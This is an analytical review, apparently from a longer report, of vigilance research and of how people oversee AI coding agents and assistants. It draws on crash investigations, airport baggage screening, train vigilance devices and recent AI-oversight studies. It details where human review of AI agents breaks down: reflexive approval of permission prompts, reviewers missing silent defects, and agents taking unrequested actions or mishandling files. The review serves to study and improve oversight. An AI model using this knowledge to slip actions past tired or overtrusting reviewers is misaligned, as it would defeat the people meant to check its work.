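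The NTSB calculated that an attentive supervisor would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start reacting in time to prevent the crash, an inference supported by sight-line measurements and braking tests. The Board also called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", which is harder to establish because the video shows that she checked the road far too little, but not why. She had supervised the car on this route 73 times, and the tablet had required nothing from her for the last 19 minutes. She may have trusted the car too much, been bored, or simply wanted to watch the show.

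Varying the tempo might help a bored supervisor, but probably not one who has already decided to watch television. Uber responded by putting a second person back in each car and limiting time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. It also installed cameras that trigger an alert in the car and a report to a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looks away from the road for several seconds.

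#### Why accidents do not give a rate

An accident report describes a lapse that coincided with a hazard, but it provides little information about lapses on trips where nothing went wrong. Suppose a hazard that needs the supervisor's help arises once in 10,000 drives, whatever the supervisor is doing. If supervisors watch their phones on 1% of drives, a hazard will coincide with phone use about once in a million drives. If they do so on half of drives, that rises to about 50 in a million. An investigator looking at one crash would find much the same video in either case.

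Uber had cameras in its test cars and could have counted its operators' lapses in attention, but program supervisors told the NTSB that they rarely reviewed the videos. Even a full count would not show how a different tempo would have changed the number of lapses.

According to the flight 188 report, air traffic controllers said that airliners dropped out of radio contact several times a shift. They would ask the airline to send the pilots a message, and contact usually returned quickly. Under federal procedures, controllers were to consider treating an aircraft as suspicious after five minutes of lost contact, but almost 30 minutes passed before anyone identified flight 188 as out of contact. Managers were also slow to pass on the warning. The NTSB concluded that frequent brief losses of contact had probably made controllers complacent.

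That is plausible, but there were other causes. Controllers changed over at two positions just as the aircraft passed through, and they had no standard way of marking whether a flight had checked in. One controller heard no reply and assumed a colleague had already transferred the aircraft.

### Artificial threats in real luggage

Airport screening offers a much larger record, because its managers insert artificial signals and count the responses. Threat image projection (TIP) software adds an X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener judges the bag as usual, and the software then gives feedback on the artificial threat. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) reports that airports typically add these images to 1% to 4% of bags. At the European airport Buser studied, the rate was 2.9%,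 and each screener saw an average of 345 artificial threats every six months.

TIP raises the signal rate but not the event rate, because it adds threats without adding bags. It also usually runs throughout the shift. It is therefore evidence about adding signals, and only indirectly about varying their rate over time.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite research in which airports with TIP detected more threats than airports without it, and screeners found their work more engaging. This is encouraging, but airports that adopt TIP may also differ in their training or equipment. TIP performance data are secret in the United States, which makes independent checks difficult.

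Scores on artificial threats seem to reflect how well people find real objects. Buser compared four years of TIP scores with 1,194 covert tests, in which people tried to take prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79.5% of the items, and those with better TIP scores were more likely to catch them. This supports using TIP to measure performance, but it doesn't show that TIP improved performance, because every screener in the comparison worked with it.

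#### Why rare threats are easy to miss

The main argument for adding threats is that people miss targets more often when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Unlike the vigilance decrement, this effect does not necessarily grow during a watch. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) demonstrated it with a simulated baggage search. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of searches containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

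Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010), in *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence*, note that people can miss 30% to 40% of targets that appear in only 1% or 2% of searches. They say this may happen because people stop searching too soon, demand more evidence before reporting a target, or press the "no" key out of habit. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found support for the habit explanation, since people who could correct their previous answer often caught their own mistakes. But habit can't be the whole explanation, because in other experiments people who were made to wait before answering still missed rare targets more often than common ones.

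#### Short bursts of frequent targets

In 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues tested a remedy for the low-prevalence effect in the laboratory. Participants searched simulated luggage for guns and knives, which appeared rarely, and got no feedback on their answers. Midway through the session, the researchers inserted a short burst of searches in which half the bags contained a target. After each answer in the burst, participants learned whether they were right and saw any target circled in red. The burst reduced the effect in the ordinary searches.

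*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* explains this as a shift in the criterion, or how willing people are to report a target. People received feedback only while targets were common, so they used the burst to estimate how common targets were in general, and the shift lasted afterwards. A later test with newly trained US airport screeners also found better detection after a burst, but all of them did the searches in the same order, so practice could have contributed.

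A burst of searches with more frequent targets is close to a varied tempo, because the signal rate rises for a while and then falls. Becker and colleagues tested whether the extra targets need to come in a burst. They had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the ordinary searches. About half the students got 50 extra searches in one burst, with a T in half of them. The others got 50 extra searches scattered through the session, all containing a T. Both arrangements improved detection in the ordinary searches by similar amounts.

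Scattered targets therefore worked about as well as a burst, which suggests that people benefit from seeing more targets rather than from the change in rate. However, the comparison slightly favored the scattered arrangement, which added 50 targets while the burst added only 25, so a burst might achieve more per target.

These experiments don't settle whether extra targets improve sensitivity or only make people less cautious. Becker and colleagues concluded from their first experiment that sensitivity had improved, because students found more targets without raising more false alarms. But false alarms were below 2.2% in every condition, so the objection about very few false alarms applies here too. The researchers acknowledge later in the paper that they could not calculate the usual measures.

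The benefit was also fairly specific. In another experiment, students looked for a T and an O, and one of the letters appeared in 80% of the extra searches. Detection of that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while detection of the other rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could easily be chance. Eye tracking in a related experiment showed that people looked more at shapes resembling the frequent target. A supervisor who gets test faults of one kind might likewise get better at finding only that kind.

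Students who got feedback on the extra searches detected more targets overall than students who did not. But this advantage did not reliably depend on whether the extra searches were present, so it may partly reflect a difference between the two groups.

TIP is a much weaker intervention than either arrangement. The scattered targets raised the share of searches with a target from 10% to 25%, whereas TIP raises it to a few percent at most, a rate at which laboratory participants still miss many targets. A burst like those in the experiments would be stronger, but screeners could not inspect passengers' bags while it lasted. Fifty extra bags would take about eight minutes at six bags a minute.

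Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence* simulated video surveillance, which is closer to supervisory work. People watched several camera feeds for two hours. They missed about 45% of threats when the session contained two, and about 25% when it contained 25. This also favors more frequent signals, but the study compared two constant rates rather than testing a varying one. Adding signals may also not be the best use of resources. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting known targets did not improve sensitivity over having two people check each image.

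### How long screeners should watch

European Union rules limit continuous inspection of X-ray images to 20 minutes. After that, a screener must take a ten-minute break or move to another job at the checkpoint. Citing an airport security expert, Buser writes that the limit is probably based on laboratory vigilance research. The basis for the limit has become more important as airports move screeners to remote rooms, where walking to and from the checkpoint uses up part of each rotation.

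Renata Meuter and Philippe Lacherez provided the first field evidence in 2016, when they analyzed threat image projection (TIP) records from an international airport with sessions of up to 30 minutes. Detection fell by 2 percentage points during a session, but only when screeners inspected more than 5.4 images a minute. The fall was small but agrees with laboratory results on event rate. Because the system did not record false alarms, the researchers could not tell whether screeners had become less sensitive or more reluctant to report a threat.

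Buser and colleagues then had 71 professional screeners inspect images for an hour in a laboratory. Some took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes and others worked straight through. Sensitivity did not decline in either group, and breaks did not affect it. However, the screeners who worked without breaks reported more distress.

Each screener did the hour twice, once with threats in half the bags and once with threats in one bag in eight. They knew the proportion in advance, but their criterion still shifted during roughly the first 20 minutes, becoming stricter when threats were rarer and looser when they were more common. Even professionals apparently had to experience the signal rate before they adjusted to it, which supports the probability-matching explanation of growing caution. The result also suggests that telling operators to expect more faults would have less effect than showing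 them some.

In a four-month trial at a European airport, 22 screeners could inspect real luggage for up to an hour at a time, while 19 others kept to about 20 minutes. The first group chose to stop after about 35 minutes on average and reported no more distress than the others. Buser suggests that airports could consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes.

As their sessions went on, screeners decided faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search. Buser reports that their detection of artificial threats fell only when they were inspecting many images a minute. But the statistics in her summary give the combined effect of time and workload on detection a positive sign, which would mean that detection held up better when work was fast. This may be a misprint, since her account agrees with Meuter and Lacherez's, but until someone resolves the discrepancy, the field evidence that detection declines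 in long, busy sessions is weaker.

The trial probably also understates the decline, because screeners could stop when they felt tired. Data from the later minutes of long sessions therefore came disproportionately from people who still felt able to continue. A fairer test would assign session lengths at random, within limits the airport considers safe.

Neither study shows that 20 minutes is a critical point, but they suggest that limits on session length should take the pace of work into account. An airport might therefore shorten sessions when queues are long. Screeners judge several bags a minute and must answer for each one, so a control-room operator who has nothing to judge for an hour may need quite different limits.

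### Railway vigilance devices

Railways have for decades checked on drivers by requiring them to act. The simplest device is the dead man's pedal or handle, which applies the brakes if the driver lets go. A vigilance device requires a response at intervals, often of about a minute or less. If the driver does not press a button or pedal, a light or buzzer gives a warning, and the brakes come on if there is still no response. On many trains, using the ordinary controls also resets the timer, so most prompts come when the driver has little else to do, which is when a designer trying to vary the tempo would want them.

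In November 2016 a tram took a sharp curve in Croydon, south London, much too fast and overturned, killing seven people. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch concluded that the driver had probably lost awareness on a stretch with little to do, possibly because of a brief sleep. The tram's safety device, which relied on pressure on the controller, did not stop the tram. A driver can keep up that pressure without paying attention. The accident is good evidence against relying on pressure alone, but it did not test devices that require a new response each time.

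Those devices should catch a driver who is unconscious or deeply asleep, but answering them may become a reflex. Researchers and investigators have long warned about this, and the laboratory evidence makes it likely. Fisk and Schneider's participants learned to detect signals automatically within several hundred trials. A driver who answers once a minute makes 480 responses in eight hours, always to the same cue with the same movement. After a year, responding probably takes little thought.

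Train records cannot show how often drivers respond without being aware of the track, because an alert driver and a drowsy one can leave the same series of presses. A quick, regular response could reflect either skill or habit. Counting brake applications would identify only the drivers who failed to respond at all. To measure awareness, researchers would have to record drivers' eye movements or brain activity at the same time, and check whether drivers pay more attention to the signals ahead after responding.

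Varying the interval would stop drivers from learning to press in rhythm before the warning appears, but they could still respond to the buzzer without thinking. Asking them for the color of the last signal or the current speed limit would require some knowledge of the situation, but it would also take their attention away from the track, as Kim and colleagues' questions took attention away from air traffic.

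### What happens after years of repetition

Habituation seems to differ across the three kinds of record. Controllers had become used to losing contact with aircraft, and responded slowly when one loss was serious. Train drivers continue to respond to vigilance devices because the brakes apply if they don't, but they may do so without paying attention. Airport screeners' average detection rate for artificial threats rose over the four years of records that Buser analyzed.

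That rise is the best evidence so far that people can keep responding to inserted signals for years. But screeners may not have become more vigilant. They saw the same library of threat images repeatedly and could have learned them, so Buser recommends replacing some regularly, for example a tenth each year. Another study she cites found that about a third of TIP images looked unrealistic, so screeners might also recognize an artificial threat by its flaws. And because the records come from one airport, changes in staff, training or equipment could have contributed to the rise.

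The covert tests could help to separate these explanations. Their results should have risen along with TIP scores if screeners had become better at finding threats in general, but not if screeners had only learned the TIP images. Buser's published summary combines the covert tests from all four years, so it does not show whether the results rose.

The workplaces could differ partly because their events require different responses. Lost radio contact was usually restored after a routine call to the airline, so controllers learned that it seldom needed more. A driver can acknowledge a vigilance device with a press without having looked at anything, whereas a screener has to look at the bag to find an artificial gun, and learns immediately whether the answer was right. *Error-prone states in visual search* found that errors tend to follow closely after other errors, especially in tasks without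 feedback, which would be consistent with feedback helping people recover from a lapse.

These jobs differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove this. A company that runs remote trains or a power station could test it better. For a year, it would give some staff a button to press and others a realistic test fault to find, at the same unpredictable times. Both groups would also get occasional unannounced faults of a kind they had not practiced. If the button group missed more of these at the end of the year than at the start, and the other group did not, the kind of response would matter more than the timing.

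## Evidence from people overseeing AI systems

Supervising an AI agent, which carries out multi-step tasks with little help, can require either a button press or an inspection. When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, needs permission to run a command, the user can grant it with one key. The user has to read or test the finished code to find out whether it is right.

Both jobs are quite different from watching for a double jump on Mackworth's clock. The reviewer has to judge every item, and faulty code can look as plausible as correct code. The work usually stays on the screen until the reviewer deals with it, and the reviewer often sets the pace.

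### Which older findings carry over

In *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, Sellen and Horvitz (2023) extend Bainbridge's warnings about automation to AI assistants and add that people defer too readily to machines. These warnings are sensible but rest mostly on analogy. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that nearly all the oversight studies it draws on predate agents that work alone for long periods.

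The half-hour decline in detection is probably the finding that applies least to AI oversight, at least when the work waits for the reviewer. A reviewer can take a break without missing anything, much as Broadbent's self-paced workers made up for their slow moments. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes watching an AI system live, which is largely uneventful, from reviewing its records later, which is repetitive. Live monitoring is closer to control-room work. Reviewing can also be too demanding. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), AI help with reading code increased programmers' workload, apparently because they had to check the AI's account of the code as well as understand the code itself.

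Findings about rare signals apply better to AI oversight. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that as AI systems become more accurate, their remaining errors become rarer and therefore easier to miss, like rare weapons in luggage. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which supervisors must be paid more to stay vigilant as the AI improves. Permission prompts raise the same concern as railway vigilance devices, because people can come to respond to either by reflex.

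### How often people approve what agents ask

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them, and the figure alone does not show carelessness. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, though a rejection may only mean that they want something different.

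Anthropic measured what people miss by paying 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

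The fall resembles a vigilance decrement, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Testers who completed 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. Anthropic also gives no refusal rate for harmless commands, so it is unclear whether the later testers had stopped reading or had become more reluctant to refuse. The testers had no project of their own to protect, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts with its classifier. But even the early figure of 17% means routine prompts gave weak protection.

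Anthropic made the classifier the default on several subscription plans in August 2026. Claude Code now returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Users therefore see fewer requests, and the ones they see are more likely to matter. Anthropic has not reported how well users judge these requests.

An experiment with people who were not software professionals suggests that fewer prompts alone do not make people more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected each action, a second relied on automated review, and a third wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information,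 deleting things and reading private data.

The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but people with rules blocked a smaller share of the unrequested actions, 20 percentage points below people who judged every action. The people with rules set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which sent most decisions back to them, and they approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. Yan compared whole designs, so the experiment does not show why they blocked fewer. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk.

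Yan's published counts imply that people who judged every action blocked about 60% of the unrequested ones, while Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The low-prevalence effect would predict a difference in this direction, since 7 in 18 actions were bad in Yan's study and only one command per session was bad in Anthropic's. But the people and tasks also differed, and Yan's participants had just practiced judging examples.

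### What changes with experience

Experienced Claude Code users hand over more decisions to the agent, according to figures from a February 2026 Anthropic study reported by Blockchain News. New users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share exceeded 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. This could mean that they had stopped approving each step and instead watched for trouble. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as reposted by The Greek Courier, adds that some of the change may come from users setting up the product to suit their preferences.

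Programmers report reading some permission requests carefully and approving others out of habit. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate. But 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at requests they did not expect. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

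People who tire of approval prompts may turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let actions through without review, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they do not show how often users skipped review without harm.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analyzed records of 400 people reviewing finished code changes proposed by AI agents. Each person had reviewed at least ten changes, and together they completed 11,429 reviews over about seven months. Between the early and late halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments per review fell by 22% from people's first reviews to their latest. Approval of human-written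 code in the same repositories did not rise.

Yu and colleagues conclude that reflexive habituation fits these results better than justified trust, because people commented less as they approved more. But better code would also produce more approvals and fewer comments, since reviewers comment mainly when they find something to object to. All four of the main agents received updates during the period, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. They also report that approval rose with a reviewer's experience and not with the calendar date, but each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate. The study therefore does not show whether reviewers should have objected more often.

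### Confident reviewers who missed the defect

In an experiment, researchers can establish whether the AI's work was correct. In *Looks Fine to Me* (October 2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues had 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it contained a visible failure, which made the supplied tests fail, and in the remaining two it contained a silent defect, which broke a less obvious requirement but passed the tests. The researchers had warned all participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

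Participants completed two rounds of three tasks, one of each kind per round, and saw their results after the first round. The researchers recorded what participants typed, tested and looked at, as well as their heart rate and breathing. After each task, participants rated their workload, how thoroughly they had checked the code and how confident they were in it.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect. They had rarely accepted the code without looking, as the following counts show:

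| How far the review got | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checked something beyond the supplied tests | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognized the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it | 10 | 18 |

In one task, the agent wrote code to add up a customer's charges, but the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a canceled charge would reveal the error, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Many participants ran a check that could not reveal the error and felt reassured. A chime prompting them to look again would have added little, since they had already looked in 65 of the 71 tasks.

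Defect detection rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, the opposite of a vigilance decrement. Seeing their results may have helped participants, as feedback did in some of the earlier experiments, and one reported suspecting "a trap" afterwards. Practice could also explain the rise, because no group went without feedback. Participants' physical arousal declined over the same session, so they became calmer as their detection improved.

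Participants who fixed a defect spent 62% of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, while those who missed it spent 43%. A system that treated inactivity as inattention would therefore tend to interrupt the more careful reviewers. Gaze was not a reliable sign of attention either.

#### A brief effect of visible failure

Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correctly completed task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure briefly makes people check more carefully, and that one success is enough to undo this.

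The evidence for this is thin. The second group had only six people, and their silent defect always came last in the round. These two figures also add up to 13 catches, while the paper's overall rate for silent defects that followed a visible failure implies 14. If the missing catch belongs to the smaller group, the difference is no longer statistically reliable. Detection was also about the same whether the silent defect came before the visible failure (39%) or after it (40%).

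### Inattention, trust and delegation

A user who approves without checking may have stopped paying attention, come to trust the agent, or decided that checking is not worth the time. In Dissanayake and colleagues' preliminary interviews with 12 people, one said that when very busy they "might not even realize" they were approving mindlessly. Another stopped checking once the system had proved reliable. A third knowingly skipped checks and called this a problem of discipline rather than awareness.

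These explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | What should reduce checking | What should restore it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declining attention | Time spent reviewing, whatever the agent's record | A rest |
| Growing trust | A run of successes | A visible failure |
| Sensible delegation | Low stakes or errors that are easy to undo | Higher stakes |

The fall among Anthropic's testers could reflect waning attention or growing trust, because someone who has seen 50 harmless prompts has both worked for a while and learned that prompts are usually harmless. A rest partway through would help separate the two, since it could restore attention but gives people no new information about the agent. Salerno and colleagues' respondents say they look harder at risky requests, which is a form of delegation.

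Delegation can be reasonable even when it lets errors through. Suppose one task in 100 has a defect, and careful checking catches every defect but adds five minutes to each task. The reviewer then spends more than eight hours for each defect caught, which is worthwhile for a payment system but not for a throwaway script.

However, a good decision depends on the reviewer estimating the risk accurately. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that some treated test results as guarantees that code was correct. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants relied on tests in a similar way and missed most of the silent defects. Changing the tempo might help people whose attention has drifted, but it would not correct a mistaken belief about what a test proves.

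### Three months of reviewing an AI tutor

The best available evidence on redesigning oversight work comes from Faas and colleagues. They followed eight tutors on a university statistics course with 159 students. Besides teaching and grading, the tutors reviewed students' conversations with an AI learning assistant, and each had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The researchers sat in on twelve weekly meetings, ran two workshops and gave out four questionnaires.

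After six weeks, the tutors called the reviewing tiring, boring and tedious. The conversations were long, and the same problems kept coming up. The tutors could not see whether their comments changed anything, and several felt cut off from the students. One said the task was time-consuming "for the wrong reasons". They complained less about workload and felt reasonably free to work in their own way.

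Faas and colleagues then made six changes for the last weeks of the course, guided by *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), an earlier framework for making oversight a better job.

| Change | What the tutors reported |
| --- | --- |
| A filter for choosing which conversations to review | Seven of the eight valued the control, and the work felt less monotonous |
| A page for sharing conversations with other tutors | A sense of community |
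| Comments on the tutors' own feedback | Useful, but too infrequent |
| A way to save conversations for later | Little discussed, though one tutor used it to raise cases with colleagues |
| Messages to students | More direct influence, but students could not reply |
| One update to the assistant, based on the tutors' feedback | A clearer purpose, and a wish for continuous updates |

The tutors still found the work repetitive and were unsure whether their reviews made a difference. They also lacked an agreed standard for how the assistant should behave, so one tutor noticed that they had given opposite verdicts on similar conversations. Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can supply that standard, because someone in charge has to set it.

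In the questionnaires, nearly every tutor reported feeling more competent after the changes, but all but one rated the task as equally or less sociable, even though they had praised the sharing page. These ratings are only weak evidence of what the changes did, because the study had eight participants, no comparison group and about three weeks of use. The study shows that redesign can somewhat improve the experience of overseeing AI, but it did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught, so it does not show that redesign makes people better at oversight.

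The tutors got bored because they were reading similar conversations and saw no effect from their work. They could already choose when to work, and sending them the same conversations faster, slower or at irregular times would not have relieved the boredom. They suggested grouping similar conversations so that one comment could cover them all.

### Whether overseeing erodes the ability to oversee

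Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces more plans, actions and explanations than its user can follow, so the user takes shortcuts, such as accepting an explanation because it reads well. The user also gets less practice at the work and so becomes less able to judge it. If developers then train the agent on users' approvals, they may reward output that users can approve without much thought.

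There is good evidence that people take shortcuts, and the experiments by Anthropic and by Dissanayake and colleagues add to it. The evidence that people lose ability is weaker, because much of what Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns people who use AI to do a task rather than people who check its work. One study they cite found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but it did not measure whether anyone became worse at catching errors. Mitchell and colleagues also rely on developers' own accounts of tedium and lost concentration.

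Dissanayake and colleagues' results support part of the argument. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, so losing programming skill would probably make someone a worse overseer. But people with more experience of AI agents fixed about as many defects as people with less. That comparison could have missed a moderate effect, because the sample was only 36 people and skilled programmers may be more willing to delegate. The airport screeners' scores did not fall over the years, but they still judged every bag themselves. As Bainbridge warned, the danger may come more from no longer doing the work than from overseeing it.

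A stronger test would randomly assign programmers to write code or to supervise an agent for several months, then have both groups look for defects without help.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorize, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. This shows that overseeing agents is harder, but not that people cannot learn to do it, and the improvement between rounds in *Looks Fine to Me* suggests that some learning can be quick. Mitchell and colleagues argue more convincingly that better explanations will not solve the problem, because explanations need an attentive and competent reader. In five of Dissanayake and colleagues' tasks, people produced evidence that exposed the defect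 without realizing what it meant.

Their proposed remedies include enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's. They also suggest planting known errors, as airports do with artificial threats, and giving reviewers who miss them a break or retraining. They acknowledge that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may start working to satisfy the measure. Planted errors seem the most promising remedy because reviewers would have to judge each item to find them, but the paper does not test any of the remedies.

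#### The European oversight duty

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will legally require human oversight of high-risk systems, which can include AI that grades or assesses students. Overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, guard against relying on it too much, and override or stop the system. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Mitchell and colleagues complain that such rules barely address whether a person can realistically do all this for every decision.

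### Forced reviews in cyber defense

One recent proposal for overseeing AI comes close to varying the tempo. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) describes a submarine crew member who monitors a network of nearly a thousand devices while also tracking nearby vessels and planning weapon use. An AI system analyzes the security alerts, many of which are harmless or impossible to fix at sea, and operators learn to ignore them.

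Under the proposal, the system would estimate the operator's workload from the submarine's data, such as its depth, the number of nearby vessels and how often it maneuvers. When the operator was busy, the AI would handle more of the low-value alerts alone. Conklin and colleagues recognize that this could teach operators to trust the AI blindly. They therefore want the system to return some cases for human review from time to time, so that operators face automation of "variable rather than constant reliability". Parasuraman and colleagues tested this idea with engine gauges.

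Forced reviews would change how often the operator has to act, but they might not make the AI's reliability seem to vary. If the AI gets 1% of its cases wrong and the system returns 20 at random for review, there is an 82% chance that all 20 are correct. The operator would then see a perfect record and have more reason to stop checking. To make the AI's reliability seem to vary, the system would have to select doubtful cases or plant errors, and change the share of errors over time.

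The benefit of forced review is still a hypothesis. Conklin and colleagues propose a design but do not test it, and no trial with human reviewers appears to have followed by early December 2026. A trial could give three groups of operators the same number of forced reviews. The first group would see only correct cases, the second would see planted errors at a steady rate, and the third would see the same total number of errors at a rate that rose and fell. Researchers would then count how many simulated intrusions each group missed outside the forced reviews.
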